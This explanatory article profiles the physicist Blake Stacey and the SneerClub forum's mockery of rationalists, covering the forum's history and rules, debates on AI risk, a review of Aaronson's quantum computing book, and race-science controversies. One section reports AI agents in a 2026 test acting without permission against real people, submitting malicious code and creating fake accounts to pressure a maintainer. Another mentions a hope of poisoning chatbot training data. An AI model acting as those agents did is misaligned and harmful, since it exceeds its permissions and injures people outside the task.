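# Blake C. Stacey, SneerClub and the mocking criticism of the rationalists

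## What is SneerClub, and what does Blake Stacey do there?

SneerClub is an internet forum whose members mock the rationalists, a community that grew up around the website LessWrong. Rationalists aim to reason better and have a strong interest in the dangers of AI. For SneerClub's members, sneering means mocking a person or text for an audience that already agrees, without having to argue the point. The forum began on Reddit in 2015 as r/SneerClub. Since 2023 it has also run on awful.systems, an independent server, alongside TechTakes, a related forum whose members make fun of the technology industry. Blake C. Stacey is a physicist who posts on awful.systems under his own name, starts some of its weekly threads and reminds people of the rules when they begin to argue too much.

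### The people it mocks

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, started in 2006. According to a short history on the EA Forum, Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 and put his old posts on it, which he and others grouped into "sequences" to be read in order. Much of that material is about cognitive bias and probability. Yudkowsky's other main subject is AI risk, the danger that AI more capable than people escapes human control and causes a catastrophe or extinction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded under another name in 2000, works on this problem. He also wrote a very long fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, through which several of the institute's larger donors first heard of the institute, according to Rice's *Timeline of the rationality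 community*.

Scott Alexander wrote regularly for LessWrong before he began his blog, Slate Star Codex, in February 2013. He has continued it since 2021 as Astral Codex Ten. The blog's readers opened a subreddit, a topic forum on Reddit, a year after it began. SneerClub's members eventually gave Alexander's readers at least as much attention as Yudkowsky's.

Effective altruism is a separate movement that shares some members with the rationalists. Its followers look for the ways of giving and working that do the most good, and some of them give priority to AI risk. SneerClub mostly targets that part of the movement. When a newcomer to r/SneerClub asked about effective altruism, one member recommended going straight to the philosopher Peter Singer and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and warned only against charities that pay think tanks to imagine future disasters.

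The forum's page on awful.systems describes its business as "hurling ordure at the TREACLES". TREACLES is a joking anagram of TESCREAL, critics' acronym for a set of overlapping philosophies about technology and the far future: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

### How the forum began and who joined

Rice dates the creation of r/SneerClub to 28 August 2015, citing the forum's moderators page on Reddit. LessWrong Wiki's *Sneer Club* gives 2016, which looks like a mistake because the same entry quotes a line from another subreddit, r/badphilosophy, that advertises SneerClub as active "since 2015".

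Users of r/badphilosophy collect and ridicule bad philosophy, and by 2015 much of what they collected came from the rationalists. A member explains in the *r/SneerClub archives*, a collection of old Reddit threads on awful.systems, that SneerClub split off because there were too many posts about them. Another member, in a different thread in the archives, recalls the problem was that Yudkowsky and LessWrong kept turning up in several subreddits about bad academic work without quite belonging in any of them. The founders took the name from Yudkowsky, who had used "Sneer Club" for groups that gather to pick on designated targets, and they put his comment in the sidebar.

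That sidebar didn't explain the forum to outsiders, and the members liked it that way. The newcomer who had found the forum by searching for "effective altruism" suggested adding a plain description. One person replied that working out the sidebar was a rite of passage. Another feared that a clearer text would bring in rationalists to swamp the forum, and someone answered that rationalists had known about it for years.

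No survey of the membership exists, only what members have written about themselves, which overrepresents the talkative. Former readers of Slate Star Codex are prominent in these accounts. One still thought the rationalists had good goals and found it useful to think in degrees of confidence instead of true and false, but objected to the execution. In this reader's view, a typical essay on the blog treated a doubtful premise as obvious, then reasoned from it, carefully and with sources, to a reactionary conclusion. A former psychology student had come to LessWrong through friends in computer science and at first enjoyed its material on cognitive bias, but grew annoyed when Yudkowsky seemed to be renaming concepts from cognitive psychology and presenting them as his own insights. A graduate student from a working-class European family could not get used to the Silicon Valley libertarianism,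 and a computer scientist objected to the "butchering of my field".

The left is well represented on SneerClub. One self-described Marxist thought that Marxists were far from a majority but more common than in the general population, because rationalists are more hostile to Marxism than to other ideologies, so an online Marxist is more likely to have a bad encounter with them and look for a place to complain. Another member thought the Marxists were simply "verbose and prolific". A third said that the only ideology SneerClub's members shared was not being Nazis. Members repeatedly object to racism in rationalist spaces, and they single out TheMotte, the forum to which the Slate Star Codex subreddit's Culture War thread moved in 2019.

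SneerClub's members disagreed about what it was for. Some wanted to work out why the rationalist project had gone wrong and whether anyone could do it better, while others came for the jokes. One member, who had watched other mocking subreddits, thought that any forum built around ridiculing a group will attract people who are hostile by temperament, however much the group deserves the ridicule, and will probably turn to bullying unless its moderators are strict.

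### A second home in 2023

In April 2023 Reddit announced that it would charge for its API, which outside apps use to read and post to the site. Altfield (2023), a technology blogger, reported that one developer had calculated a bill of $20 million a year, that the most popular apps were preparing to shut down, and that moderators planned to close their subreddits in protest on 12 June. Altfield also reported that about 2,000 people a day were already signing up to servers that run Lemmy, an open-source alternative to Reddit. The protest lasted more than a week. Platformer's *What we're learning from the Reddit blackout* reported that some moderators had relabelled ordinary forums as not safe for work because Reddit doesn't run advertisements on forums with that label.

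Awful.systems runs Lemmy, and its SneerClub opened around that time. Stacey's account there dates from 27 June 2023. Given the timing, the Reddit dispute is the most likely reason for the move, but this is an inference, because neither Altfield nor Platformer mentions SneerClub.

The Reddit forum survived, and a mid-2024 post on awful.systems seems to announce a return to it, with the joke that if Reddit was going to sell its users' words to Google, members might as well supply some sludge. By early 2026, people were copying posts from the Reddit forum to the awful.systems one, whose page called the Reddit forum "our twin". Neither forum is large by internet standards. The awful.systems SneerClub listed 969 readers in September 2024 and 1,247 in the spring of 2026.

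Awful.systems is small partly by choice. Lemmy servers exchange posts, so someone with an account on one can comment on another, and an administrator has to decide which servers to connect to. The administrator of awful.systems, who goes by "self", refused to connect to Threads, Meta's social network. In the same discussion, *now that threads is starting to federate*, self wrote of wanting the server to have a handful of forums and stay small enough to serve its regulars, and thought that running a huge server with no focus would be miserable.

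### Stacey's work and his role

Stacey is a physicist, and physics is one of the subjects on which he criticises rationalist writers. He works on the interpretation of quantum mechanics, particularly QBism, which treats quantum probabilities as an agent's degrees of belief about the consequences of her own actions. Fuchs and Stacey (2016), in *QBism*, give his affiliation as the physics department of the University of Massachusetts Boston. They describe QBism as a mixture of philosophy and a hard mathematical problem, which is to rewrite quantum mechanics using only probabilities instead of the usual amplitudes.

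The name QBism started as an abbreviation of "Quantum Bayesianism". "Bayesian" is also a favourite word among rationalists, who use it for the habit of updating one's beliefs by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. QBists mean something else by it. When DeBrota and Stacey (2018) address whether QBism is about Bayes' rule in *FAQBism*, they say that being Bayesian is "about something more fundamental". In *Ideas Abandoned en Route to QBism*, Stacey (2019) complains that colleagues keep citing a 2002 paper as the definition of QBism when it belongs to an earlier and looser school. He also goes through ideas from that period, some of them published, that he now considers fallacious.

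Stacey is reputed to be a SneerClub moderator, but the public evidence for that is thin. In one comment in the Reddit archive, the writer claims to be a physicist in quantum information theory and links those words to Stacey's list of papers. The archive leaves out user names, so the link does not establish who wrote the comment, nor does it show that the writer was a moderator.

The evidence from awful.systems is better. By late 2025 Stacey's account had 12 posts and 613 comments. Eight of the posts opened a "Stubsack", the weekly TechTakes thread for remarks too slight for their own posts. The writer David Gerard began the series, and Stacey is one of several people who continue it. Lemmy puts an M next to the names of a forum's moderators. Gerard's name has an M in a weekly thread opened by the user self, but Stacey's has none in copies of other weekly threads. Copies on other servers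 can miss these marks, and a mark in TechTakes would not settle who moderates SneerClub. Stacey certainly speaks to other users about the rules as if entitled to, and these statements are the fullest account of the rules on awful.systems.

### The rules and the reasons for them

The forum's main rule, posted on its page by September 2024, is "This is sneer club, not debate club. Unless it's amusing debate." Under a stricter rule beside it, members should especially not debate race scientists, the critics' name for people who claim that racial groups differ in average intelligence for genetic reasons. Moderators ban any who get in and delete what they wrote.

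Stacey restated the first rule in a Stubsack in the autumn of 2025, for both the regulars and "those joining from elsewhere", who on a Lemmy server may never have seen the forum's page. "We are here to sneer, not to bicker," he wrote. He said the purpose was to mock the outside world, and that anybody who wanted to settle large questions of ideology had to be extraordinarily amusing about it. He told people who felt tempted to debate to go and touch some grass.

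A few months later he extended the principle to scientific papers. Awful.systems is not debate club, he wrote, "nor is it peer-review club", so members don't have to pick through the sentences of a preprint (a paper posted before peer review) or write at length about its details. He argued that the broader failings of the research culture behind a paper can make a more interesting and valuable discussion. That is a defensible choice of topic, but a field with bad habits still produces some sound papers, and the principle excuses members from the only work that would show whether a particular paper is wrong.

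One member of the Reddit forum had given a blunter reason for avoiding debate, writing that most people there did not want to waste time arguing about something obviously moronic with people who should know better.

In practice, the rules allow plenty of serious work if members choose to do it. Stacey has posted a long technical critique of *Quantum Computing Since Democritus*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, a frequent target. Another regular on awful.systems tried to work out who controls Lighthaven, the rationalists' conference campus in Berkeley, using the tax filings of rationalist charities and later documents from a bankruptcy case. The regular presented the answer as a hypothesis. On Reddit, someone considering a career in AI safety asked why a member had called existential-risk charities suspect, and got several patient replies and some career advice. A visitor to the same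 thread who called the forum a circlejerk got jokes, insults and a couple of point-by-point answers.

Those exchanges depended on the goodwill of whoever was reading that day. A rationalist who comes to awful.systems to correct a false statement has no right to be heard, and a race scientist won't be heard even if he is funny. The lack of objections to a claim on SneerClub is therefore very weak evidence that the claim is sound, because the people most likely to object know they are unwelcome and moderators may have removed any objections that were posted.

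The rules also barely cover how members treat their targets, which was the concern of the member who expected mocking forums to turn into bullying. Some targets read the forum, though they are not its intended audience. In *De-sneering my life*, a post on his blog, Aaronson announced that he had stopped looking at the forum for good, on the advice of many friends. He added that the sneerers had been begging him to stop too.

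## How do Stacey and SneerClub argue against rationalist claims about AI and science?

Most of Stacey's comments on AI and the rationalists are a few lines long, and some are only insults. When an article called Yudkowsky a "controversial AI theorist", Stacey replied that the title just means "guy who makes shit up", without saying what Yudkowsky had made up. When somebody asked how a person comes to write a certain way, Stacey answered that the first step is not to have an editor, and the second is to spend nearly two decades in a cult that venerates you for not having one. He named nobody, but the description fits Yudkowsky. The insult also offers a plausible explanation for long-winded prose, since admirers don't ask a writer for cuts.

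Stacey's remark about *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* is easier to check. He thought that Yudkowsky had invented problems in the Harry Potter books and ignored their real ones because he had worked from fan wikis. Stacey gave no examples, but a member of the Reddit forum supplied one. In J. K. Rowling's books, the Dementors, monsters that feed on happiness, are a metaphor for depression. Yudkowsky makes them stand for death, so that his Harry can defeat them by imagining a future without it. The example supports the complaint that Yudkowsky bent the story to suit his message, which fan fiction writers are free to do, but it doesn't show that he relied on wikis.

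Stacey argues more fully in a comment comparing Yudkowsky with Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularised the idea of a technological "singularity". He posted it in a SneerClub thread on awful.systems, where he is marked as a moderator. As he remembered it, Kurzweil's pitch was that the singularity followed from what scientists had found, while Yudkowsky's was that scientists weren't rational enough to accept the truth, so people should listen to him. If that is right, readers have less to check Yudkowsky's claims against. But this is still an argument about whom to trust, and Yudkowsky could be a bad guide to science in general and still be correct about AI.

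In autumn 2025 Stacey called the whole field of AI research "corrupt", citing the refereeing policies of two large AI conferences. NeurIPS told its reviewers that they could talk to chatbots to understand a concept better. AAAI planned to add an AI-generated review to the first round of its 2026 refereeing, along with AI summaries of the reviewers' discussions. AAAI called this a pilot programme, but Stacey thought that made no difference, because the field had accepted "the bullshit fountain as a tool". His examples are about refereeing, and they support his charge against the whole field only if chatbots are useless for research.

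He seems to have believed something close to that. In the spring of 2026 he posted, without comment, a passage in which someone on Reddit's physics forum said that chatbots had become no better at producing meaningful science in the past year or two, only at producing nonsense that looked like science. That September, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A computer has checked the proof.

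The worry about nonsense has held up better. Stacey also posted a *Nature* article about Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher who invented a skin disease and uploaded two fake studies of it in early 2024. Within weeks, chatbots were describing the disease as real. Stacey said this gave him hope that people could poison the training data on any sufficiently narrow technical topic.

### The book SneerClub didn't want to read

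In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which makes their case about AI risk to the general public. Stacey doesn't seem to have reviewed it, but another member of the awful.systems forum opened a thread about it by summarising what LessWrong's readers thought.

The best objection in that summary came from a reviewer, probably Clara Collier, who takes AI doom seriously herself. Yudkowsky worked out his story before the rise of deep learning, in which engineers train large neural networks on data instead of writing the rules by hand, and she complained that it had hardly changed since. She also thought it unworkable to ban people from owning more than eight of the best 2024 graphics chips without international monitoring. In *More Was Possible*, Collier found the book more accessible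 than its authors' earlier writing but "significantly less coherent".

The member who wrote the summary advised against giving the reviewer too much credit, since she still believed in doom. Another wrote, "I haven't read the damn book and I never will". That member was answering a LessWrong commenter's guess that the book was meant for people with IQs above 120. The member made the sensible point that a good enough writer can explain modern science to anyone of average intelligence. But members took the substantial criticism in the thread from the people SneerClub mocks.

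### The case against AI risk

The Reddit archive has a more complete argument, in the thread a newcomer started by asking about effective altruism. A member wrote it for the person considering a career in AI safety.

The member began by noting how little anyone knows about intelligence. Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, had suggested in a talk that human intelligence is the result of trade-offs, in which case there may be no single quantity for a machine to maximise. The member also doubted that an AI could repeatedly redesign itself to be more intelligent, as in many rationalist scenarios. Even a very intelligent AI might have complicated motives and no wish to turn the world into paperclips, the rationalists' stock example of a trivial goal pursued without limit. If it did want to kill everyone, it would have to contend with human numbers and logistics, and access to the internet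 wouldn't give it the workers and materials it would need.

The member's other complaint was that rationalists make up their probabilities, plugging in values that "feel" right with no way to derive them from evidence. These numbers matter a great deal to people who decide where to give by multiplying the size of a harm by its probability. If killer AI is unlikely enough, they should all be working on the threat of mass extinction or nuclear weapons instead. The member admitted to having little evidence too, but thought the rationalists had no more.

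Someone replied that this missed the point. They said that most rationalists were unsure too, although they leaned towards catastrophe, and that the questions were open because nobody was studying them, so it made sense to pay experts to do so. This is a good answer to the doubts about intelligence and motives, since not knowing whether something is dangerous is a reason to find out. It doesn't address the made-up probabilities, which matter because how much money the research deserves depends partly on how likely the danger is. Governments have since accepted some of the argument. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute announced the first 60 projects in a £27 million research programme on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend.

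Another member granted that alignment was hard, but compared it to ensuring all nations get fair access to a space elevator, which nobody can build or is trying to build. The comparison was poor even then, because OpenAI's founders had set out to build human-level AI.

Members were still arguing about this on awful.systems in September 2025. Stingpie, a visitor from another server, thought a superintelligent AI would stay on good terms with people because they could rebuild it if something destroyed it. That assumes it would still need people for repairs. Stingpie also thought superintelligence would not arrive this century, because simulating one human brain in real time would take 800 petaflops (800 quadrillion calculations a second) and far faster links between chips than any computer has. By stingpie's own figures, the fastest supercomputer already had twice that processing speed, so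 the obstacle was the links.

The regulars weren't all convinced, and they debated the point even though SneerClub is officially not a debate club. One pointed out that people built working aircraft without first making a perfect artificial feather, though the same person called speculation about superintelligence "basically theology". Another replied that engineers outdid birds only because aircraft don't have to reproduce themselves, whereas a runaway AI presumably would.

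### What 2026 did to the argument

People now try to measure AI self-improvement. METR, an organisation that studies the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, has published an independent assessment of the acceleration of AI research and development at Anthropic in October 2026. Even if AI is speeding up the work of making better AI, that is only part of the loop that the SneerClub member doubted. The loop would also require a machine that can keep improving itself without people and without diminishing gains.

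The idea that intelligence consists of trade-offs is now somewhat less convincing. The Navier–Stokes problem was one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute posed in 2000 with a $1 million prize for each, according to Quanta Magazine. Any compromises evolution made in the human brain haven't kept machines from beating experts at some very hard reasoning. Trade-offs may still explain why an AI that is brilliant at proofs is mediocre at something else. Proofs also suit AI unusually well because a computer can check them.

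The large number of humans is also less reassuring than it used to be. Software is easy to copy, which let OpenAI put 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem.

The evidence on whether an AI has the means to act comes from a routine test of AI agents' hacking skills. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers during the test on 28 July 2026 and discovered that some agents had been acting against real people and organisations without permission. The institute counted 19 such actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as reported in Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute knew of no harm to anyone.

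The test conditions were unusually permissive. The agents had access to the open internet, and the testers had disabled some safety filters. Cyber Daily reported that the institute had also set up the tasks incorrectly, with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. It also reported that the testers hadn't thought it necessary to forbid the models to manipulate people.

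Even so, the incident undercuts part of the premise, because an AI with no hands tried, unprompted, to get people to do things for it. But slipping bad code into a software project is far from assembling the means to kill everyone, so most of the member's doubt about workers and materials still stands.

The incident casts more doubt on the hope that an AI's complicated motives would protect people. These models had been through alignment training and nobody had given them a goal like making paperclips, yet they acted against real people during a routine test. In October, AISI published a follow-up report that treated the incident as a failure of alignment.

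None of these events shows how likely extinction is. METR assessed the pace of research, and the institute counted incidents in one badly configured test. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman one. Any probability of doom depends on guesses about all three, so the member's complaint about made-up numbers still holds. It also applies to the member's own advice to work on ecology because AI is less urgent, since that advice relies on a low probability that nobody has measured either.

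### The review of Aaronson's book

Stacey argues differently when the subject is quantum physics. His longest piece of this kind is a review of *Quantum Computing Since Democritus*, a 2013 book that Scott Aaronson based on his lectures. The review began as comments that Stacey posted under the user name blakestacey in a SneerClub thread of 29 August 2025. The thread's opening post consisted of a quotation and the word "Psychopath". He then expanded his comments into an essay for MoreWrite, a forum on awful.systems where people ask for criticism of their writing.

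Aaronson works professionally in quantum computing, and one member of the Reddit forum insisted that nobody there dismissed his expertise in it. Stacey says he isn't the best reader for the computer science in Aaronson's book. He concentrates on how well Aaronson supports his main idea, that quantum mechanics is about information and probability more than matter or energy. Stacey considers this view defensible but thinks Aaronson has defended it badly.

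The most technical part of the review is about why quantum theory uses complex numbers, which are built with i, the square root of −1. Ordinary probabilities are never negative and add up to 1. In quantum mechanics, physicists work with amplitudes, which can be negative or complex, and the squares of their sizes add up to 1. Aaronson tells readers that they would inevitably arrive at quantum mechanics if they tried to allow negative probabilities. Stacey calls this a bait-and-switch, or at best poor organisation, because negative numbers aren't enough and Aaronson has to bring in complex ones later.

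Aaronson's first argument for complex numbers is that if an operation can run for one second, it should be possible to run it for half a second. Every operation therefore needs a "square root", an operation that gives the original when done twice. In a system with two amplitudes, the matrix diag(1, −1) leaves the first alone and flips the sign of the second. It has no square root among real 2×2 matrices. Squaring a real matrix squares its determinant, so the result can't have a negative determinant, but diag(1, −1) has determinant −1. With complex numbers, diag(1, i) is a square root, because i × i = −1.

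Stacey replies that a theory with real amplitudes doesn't have to allow the flip. It can limit change over time to rotations, and a rotation by 40 degrees is two rotations by 20. The flip is a reflection, which no series of rotations in two dimensions can produce. He adds that the rotation-only theory is the proper counterpart of the usual one, in which a system changes over a time t by the operation e^(−iHt), where H represents its energy. The real version is e^(At), where A is an antisymmetric matrix, one that changes sign when its rows and columns are swapped. In both theories, halving t gives an operation that produces the full change when applied twice.

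Stacey is right that requiring half-operations doesn't force anyone to use complex numbers, since every rotation, in any number of dimensions, has a real square root that is also a rotation. Aaronson's argument works only if one insists that the flip must be possible in a two-amplitude system. Complex numbers are still slightly tidier, because with them every allowed operation has a square root and none has to be excluded.

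In his second argument, Aaronson counts the real numbers needed to specify a mixed state, which describes a system when there is also ordinary uncertainty about which quantum state it is in. A system with N levels needs N² numbers if amplitudes are complex and N(N+1)/2 if they are real, so a two-level system needs 4 in the complex theory and 3 in the real theory. Two such systems together have four levels and need 16 numbers in the complex theory and 10 in the real theory. In the complex theory, multiplying the counts for the two parts gives 4 × 4 = 16, the number needed for the pair. In the real theory, it gives 3 × 3 = 9, one too few, so measuring each part and comparing the results would leave something about the pair unknown.

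Stacey notes that this argument for complex numbers relies on further assumptions. One is the standard rule for combining systems, the tensor product. Another, called tomographic locality, is that measurements on the parts should be enough to determine the state of the whole. Stacey asks whether a world without tomographic locality would be stranger than one with entanglement, where two particles can have a definite joint state although neither has one of its own. He thinks Aaronson has replaced one "brute fact" with another.

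This objection is weaker than the one about rotations. Every derivation starts from some assumption, and Stacey says that the counting argument is well regarded by people who try to rebuild quantum theory from simpler principles. The objection counts against Aaronson mainly because he had promised his readers something better than brute facts. Stacey briefly answers a third argument, which relies on a convenient property of complex amplitudes noticed by the physicist Bill Wootters, by pointing out that Wootters also found a convenient property that holds only for real amplitudes.

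A commenter on the essay, who had taken one course in quantum computing, made Aaronson's position look weaker. The course's first homework exercise was to show that a quantum computer limited to real amplitudes can do everything an ordinary quantum computer can, with one extra qubit. Stacey agreed that physics in its usual form needs complex numbers, but he knew of no way to derive this from computation. This is awkward for Aaronson's book, which is supposed to explain the core of quantum mechanics through computer science.

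Some of Stacey's other criticisms can be checked against a source. Aaronson says that the "free will theorem" of John Conway and Simon Kochen uses the standard Bell experiment, the usual test for quantum correlations between distant particles. Stacey answers that the theorem uses a pair of spin-1 particles and a special set of 33 directions, and that Conway and Kochen explicitly say Bell's inequalities aren't enough. Other complaints are about tone, which he calls "smarmy", or teaching. Aaronson presents complex amplitudes as something physics students reach after years of study, but Stacey says he met them in his first term at college.

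Stacey sneers in the review too. Aaronson recalls experts in quantum field theory asking him to explain Bell's inequality, and says he felt as if Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, had asked about the Pythagorean theorem. Stacey writes, "And then, did anyone clap?", which is an internet way of suggesting that a story is invented, though he has no evidence that this one is. His explanation of why the comparison fails would be just as good without the joke: Wiles's problem descends directly from the Pythagorean theorem, while a field theorist may not have needed Bell's inequality since university.

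Stacey can argue carefully. He quotes Aaronson at length, identifies the step he thinks is wrong and offers an alternative that other people can test. He does much less of this when he comments on AI, and being right about rotations doesn't make him an authority on whether AI is dangerous.

Stacey is also less reliable on the one topic he says is outside his field. Under Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements impossible to prove or disprove. Aaronson derives the theorem from the halting problem, the fact that no program can always determine whether other programs will finish. Stacey objects that this derivation requires a stronger assumption than consistency. That is true of its simplest version, but Gödel's own 1931 proof also needed a stronger assumption, which J. Barkley Rosser removed only in 1936. In his original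 comment, posted as blakestacey, Stacey qualified the objection with "as I understand it", but he cut those words from the essay.

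## How well founded are the charges of race science and cult-like behaviour?

SneerClub's most serious charges concern the rationalists themselves more than their arguments. Its members say the rationalist community is a home for race science and behaves like a cult, and each charge can mean several things. The mildest version of the first charge is that some rationalists believe in race science, a stronger one is that other rationalists tolerate these people, and the strongest is that such beliefs are central to the community. A member of the Reddit forum came close to the strongest version in the thread *Where did this sub come from?*, writing that the politics of rationalist discussions "mostly ranges from Nazi to Nazi-curious".

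The word "cult" is just as ambiguous. Calling the rationalists a cult can mean that they share a few habits with cults, that their community keeps producing small abusive groups, or that the whole community is a cult.

### The Culture War thread

Much of the argument about race science goes back to a weekly thread on the Slate Star Codex subreddit. Arguments about Trump, race and gender had begun to take over the subreddit, so the moderators confined them to this thread. In Slate Star Codex's *RIP Culture War Thread* (2019), Alexander recalls that the rest of the subreddit went back to subjects like medicine and cognitive science. The thread, which he rarely read, grew to thousands of comments a week, some from people who had never heard of his blog.

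The thread's admirers thought it was the best place on the internet to discuss politics with people who disagreed, while critics called it a nest of neo-Nazis and held Alexander responsible. He said that some critics told his friends to drop him and that one called the clinic where he worked to try to get him fired. Around October 2018 he asked the moderators to move the thread somewhere without his name on it. The moderators closest to the thread strongly objected, but a group of moderators and others involved voted 5–4 to close it. Early in 2019 its supporters reopened it as a separate subreddit, r/TheMotte, where the top post had 4,243 comments after a week.

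Alexander denied that the thread had been right-wing. In his readers' survey, 51% of its participants placed themselves left of centre and 49% right of centre. Only about 14% were at least somewhat favourable to Trump, 7% identified as alt-right and one person identified as a neo-Nazi. But he also wrote that some participants opposed racial discrimination while thinking there could be genetic differences between races, and that milder views like this were more popular than the outrageous ones. He therefore conceded the mildest form of the charge, at least for the thread. The survey is also limited evidence against the charge, because someone can be left of centre and still believe in race science.

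A few days later Aaronson, one of the friends who had urged Alexander to cut his ties with the thread, welcomed the move on his own blog. A commenter there begged him to believe that the thread really had been bad. The commenter had once loved Slate Star Codex and had spent more than two years in the thread arguing with white nationalists, sometimes calmly and sometimes with mockery. "We lost that debate," the commenter wrote, because the racists outnumbered their opponents and never ran out of time. Other liberals left, which made the imbalance worse, and eventually the commenter gave up too and started reading SneerClub for relief. The commenter blamed Alexander only for denying that the thread was biased, not for giving racists a platform.

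Aaronson had spent some hours reading the thread because of SneerClub's complaints. He agreed that it contained appalling comments, but said that as often as not someone further down had calmly rebutted or gently mocked them. He thought few places on the internet still worked like that. The commenter replied that they knew about the calm rebuttals because they had written some of them.

Both descriptions could be accurate, since a racist comment can get more votes than the good reply underneath it. The commenter linked to popular defences of white nationalism that had drawn little disagreement, but admitted the examples were cherry-picked. Another former participant gave a similar account and added that calling someone a white nationalist could get you banned. Aaronson eventually said he couldn't reconcile Alexander's survey with so many first-hand reports. He wondered whether decent readers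 had looked for whatever would upset them and scrolled past the rest.

### Counting people and counting comments

The commenter objected mainly that Alexander's survey had counted people, while anyone who opens a thread sees comments. Suppose a thread has 70 left-wing users who write one comment each and 30 right-wing users who write ten each. The right would write 300 of the 370 comments, or 81%, with only 30% of the users.

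Nobody in the exchange had figures for the thread. The commenter cited an analysis of a 2018 survey in which right-wingers outnumbered left-wingers among the frequent commenters on Alexander's main blog. The commenter acknowledged that the blog and the subreddit were different places.

Alexander had also tried counting comments. He picked ten at random and judged four to be neutral, three left-wing and three conservative. This method gives prolific users their proper weight, but ten comments are far too few. Even if two-thirds of the thread's political comments had been right-wing, a random six of them would include three or fewer right-wing comments about one time in three. The commenter also objected to sampling on the grounds that most comments express no opinion on anything controversial, so the useful sample would be of comments about race.

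Whether racists dominated the thread is unknown, but they were clearly tolerated there, since Alexander wrote that everyone he had listed, including the alt-right, had a right to speak. He considered this tolerance a virtue, while SneerClub's members, whose own forum bans race scientists, consider it a fault. It doesn't make race science central to the rationalists, because the moderators had created the thread to keep such arguments away from everything else.

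### The newspaper article and the email

In a February 2021 *New York Times* article about Slate Star Codex, the technology reporter Cade Metz wrote that Alexander had "aligned himself" with Charles Murray, whose book *The Bell Curve* connects IQ with race. Alexander replied in *Statement on New York Times Article* that he had agreed with Murray in doubting that a 55-year-old Kentucky trucker could learn to code, and in favouring a guaranteed basic income. The paragraph he quotes from his old post supports his account, as it doesn't mention race.

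Aaronson (2021), in *A grand anticlimax*, found no false statements in the article but thought Metz had used loaded wording and omissions to make innocent facts look sinister. He had talked to Metz for many hours and told him that rationalism could also lead people away from extremism. He said Alexander's charity towards right-wing views had persuaded some readers not to vote for Trump. Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says* accused the Times of misinforming its readers. Matthew Yglesias, in his newsletter Slow Boring, called the article terrible but found Alexander's view of it too conspiratorial. Alexander believed the Times was punishing him for publicly objecting to its plan to print his real name.

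Better evidence than Metz's appeared soon afterwards, when Topher Brennan, an acquaintance of Alexander's, posted screenshots of an email that he said Alexander had sent him in February 2014. The email is probably genuine. According to Newcomer's *Weekend reading*, Brennan called the screenshots "100% real", and Alexander declined to comment when asked whether he disputed the email.

In the email, Alexander defended spending time on the neoreactionaries, an anti-democratic movement he had criticised at length in public. He listed "HBD" first among the things they had got right. The term is short for "human biodiversity", a name that believers in race science use for their views. Alexander wrote that HBD was "probably partially correct or at least very non-provably not-correct", and he asked Brennan never to tell anyone he had said so.

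segyges, in *The Scott Alexander Email*, reprints the text with a hostile commentary. The commentary follows the links Alexander gave, one of which leads to a long article on the gap in test scores between Black and white Americans and its likely heritability. segyges concludes that Alexander thought Black Americans were probably less intelligent for genetic reasons. This is a fair reading of the links, though it drops Alexander's hedges. Other parts of the commentary are much weaker. Alexander had mentioned a theory that poetry declined because too many people went to university, and segyges suggests that he was blaming Black students, whom the theory, as quoted, never mentions.

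A LessWrong reader defended Alexander when someone shared *Human biodiversity (Part 4)*, an article about him by the philosopher David Thorstad. The reader pointed out that in the email Alexander describes neoreactionary writing as mostly garbage with a few nuggets of gold, and says he can tune out the garbage. This defence works for monarchy and feudalism, which Alexander wanted the neoreactionaries to drop, but not for race science, because he lists "the HBD" among the important things he had learned from them.

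The email is good evidence that the rationalists' most popular blogger took race science seriously in 2014 and hid it. It also makes his 2021 statement less candid than it looks. He was right about the post Metz had cited, but he also called the implication that he shared Murray's views on race a "weirdly brazen type of falsehood" without saying what his own views were. Those views may have changed between 2014 and 2021.

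### Manifest and Moskovitz

Effective altruists have argued about the same problem. In January 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism condemned an old email by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a leading writer on AI risk, for its racist language. Hashim (2023) posted the one-paragraph statement as *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, replied that the Centre had made a wrong claim and pretended to speak for a community it didn't represent. In an archived copy his reply has 177 points and the statement has 5. These readers clearly did not want a quick condemnation issued in their name, though that doesn't mean they agreed with Bostrom.

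The next dispute was about Manifest, a 2024 conference at Lighthaven, the rationalists' campus, on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Critics, including reporters for the *Guardian*, objected to speakers with racist views. The writer TracingWoodgrains, who had praised the Culture War thread in 2019, replied on the EA Forum in *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024*. The post called the newspaper's article a smear by people who had read a guest list and never attended. The guest list is still reasonable evidence for the charge of tolerance, which concerns whom the organisers were willing to invite, though it doesn't show what anyone said at the conference.

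Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, became the charge's most important supporter that summer. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, give away their money through Good Ventures, a major funder of effective altruism. In June 2024 they announced in *An update from Good Ventures* that they would stop funding a handful of causes that made up less than 5% of their yearly grants, including building up the rationalist community. In discussions on the EA Forum, Moskovitz wrote that rationalists were the force that "actively makes room for it", apparently meaning racism. He blamed their norm of "decoupling", or judging an idea separately from its associations and likely uses. He wrote that he couldn't choose the community's norms, "but I can control whether I fuel it".

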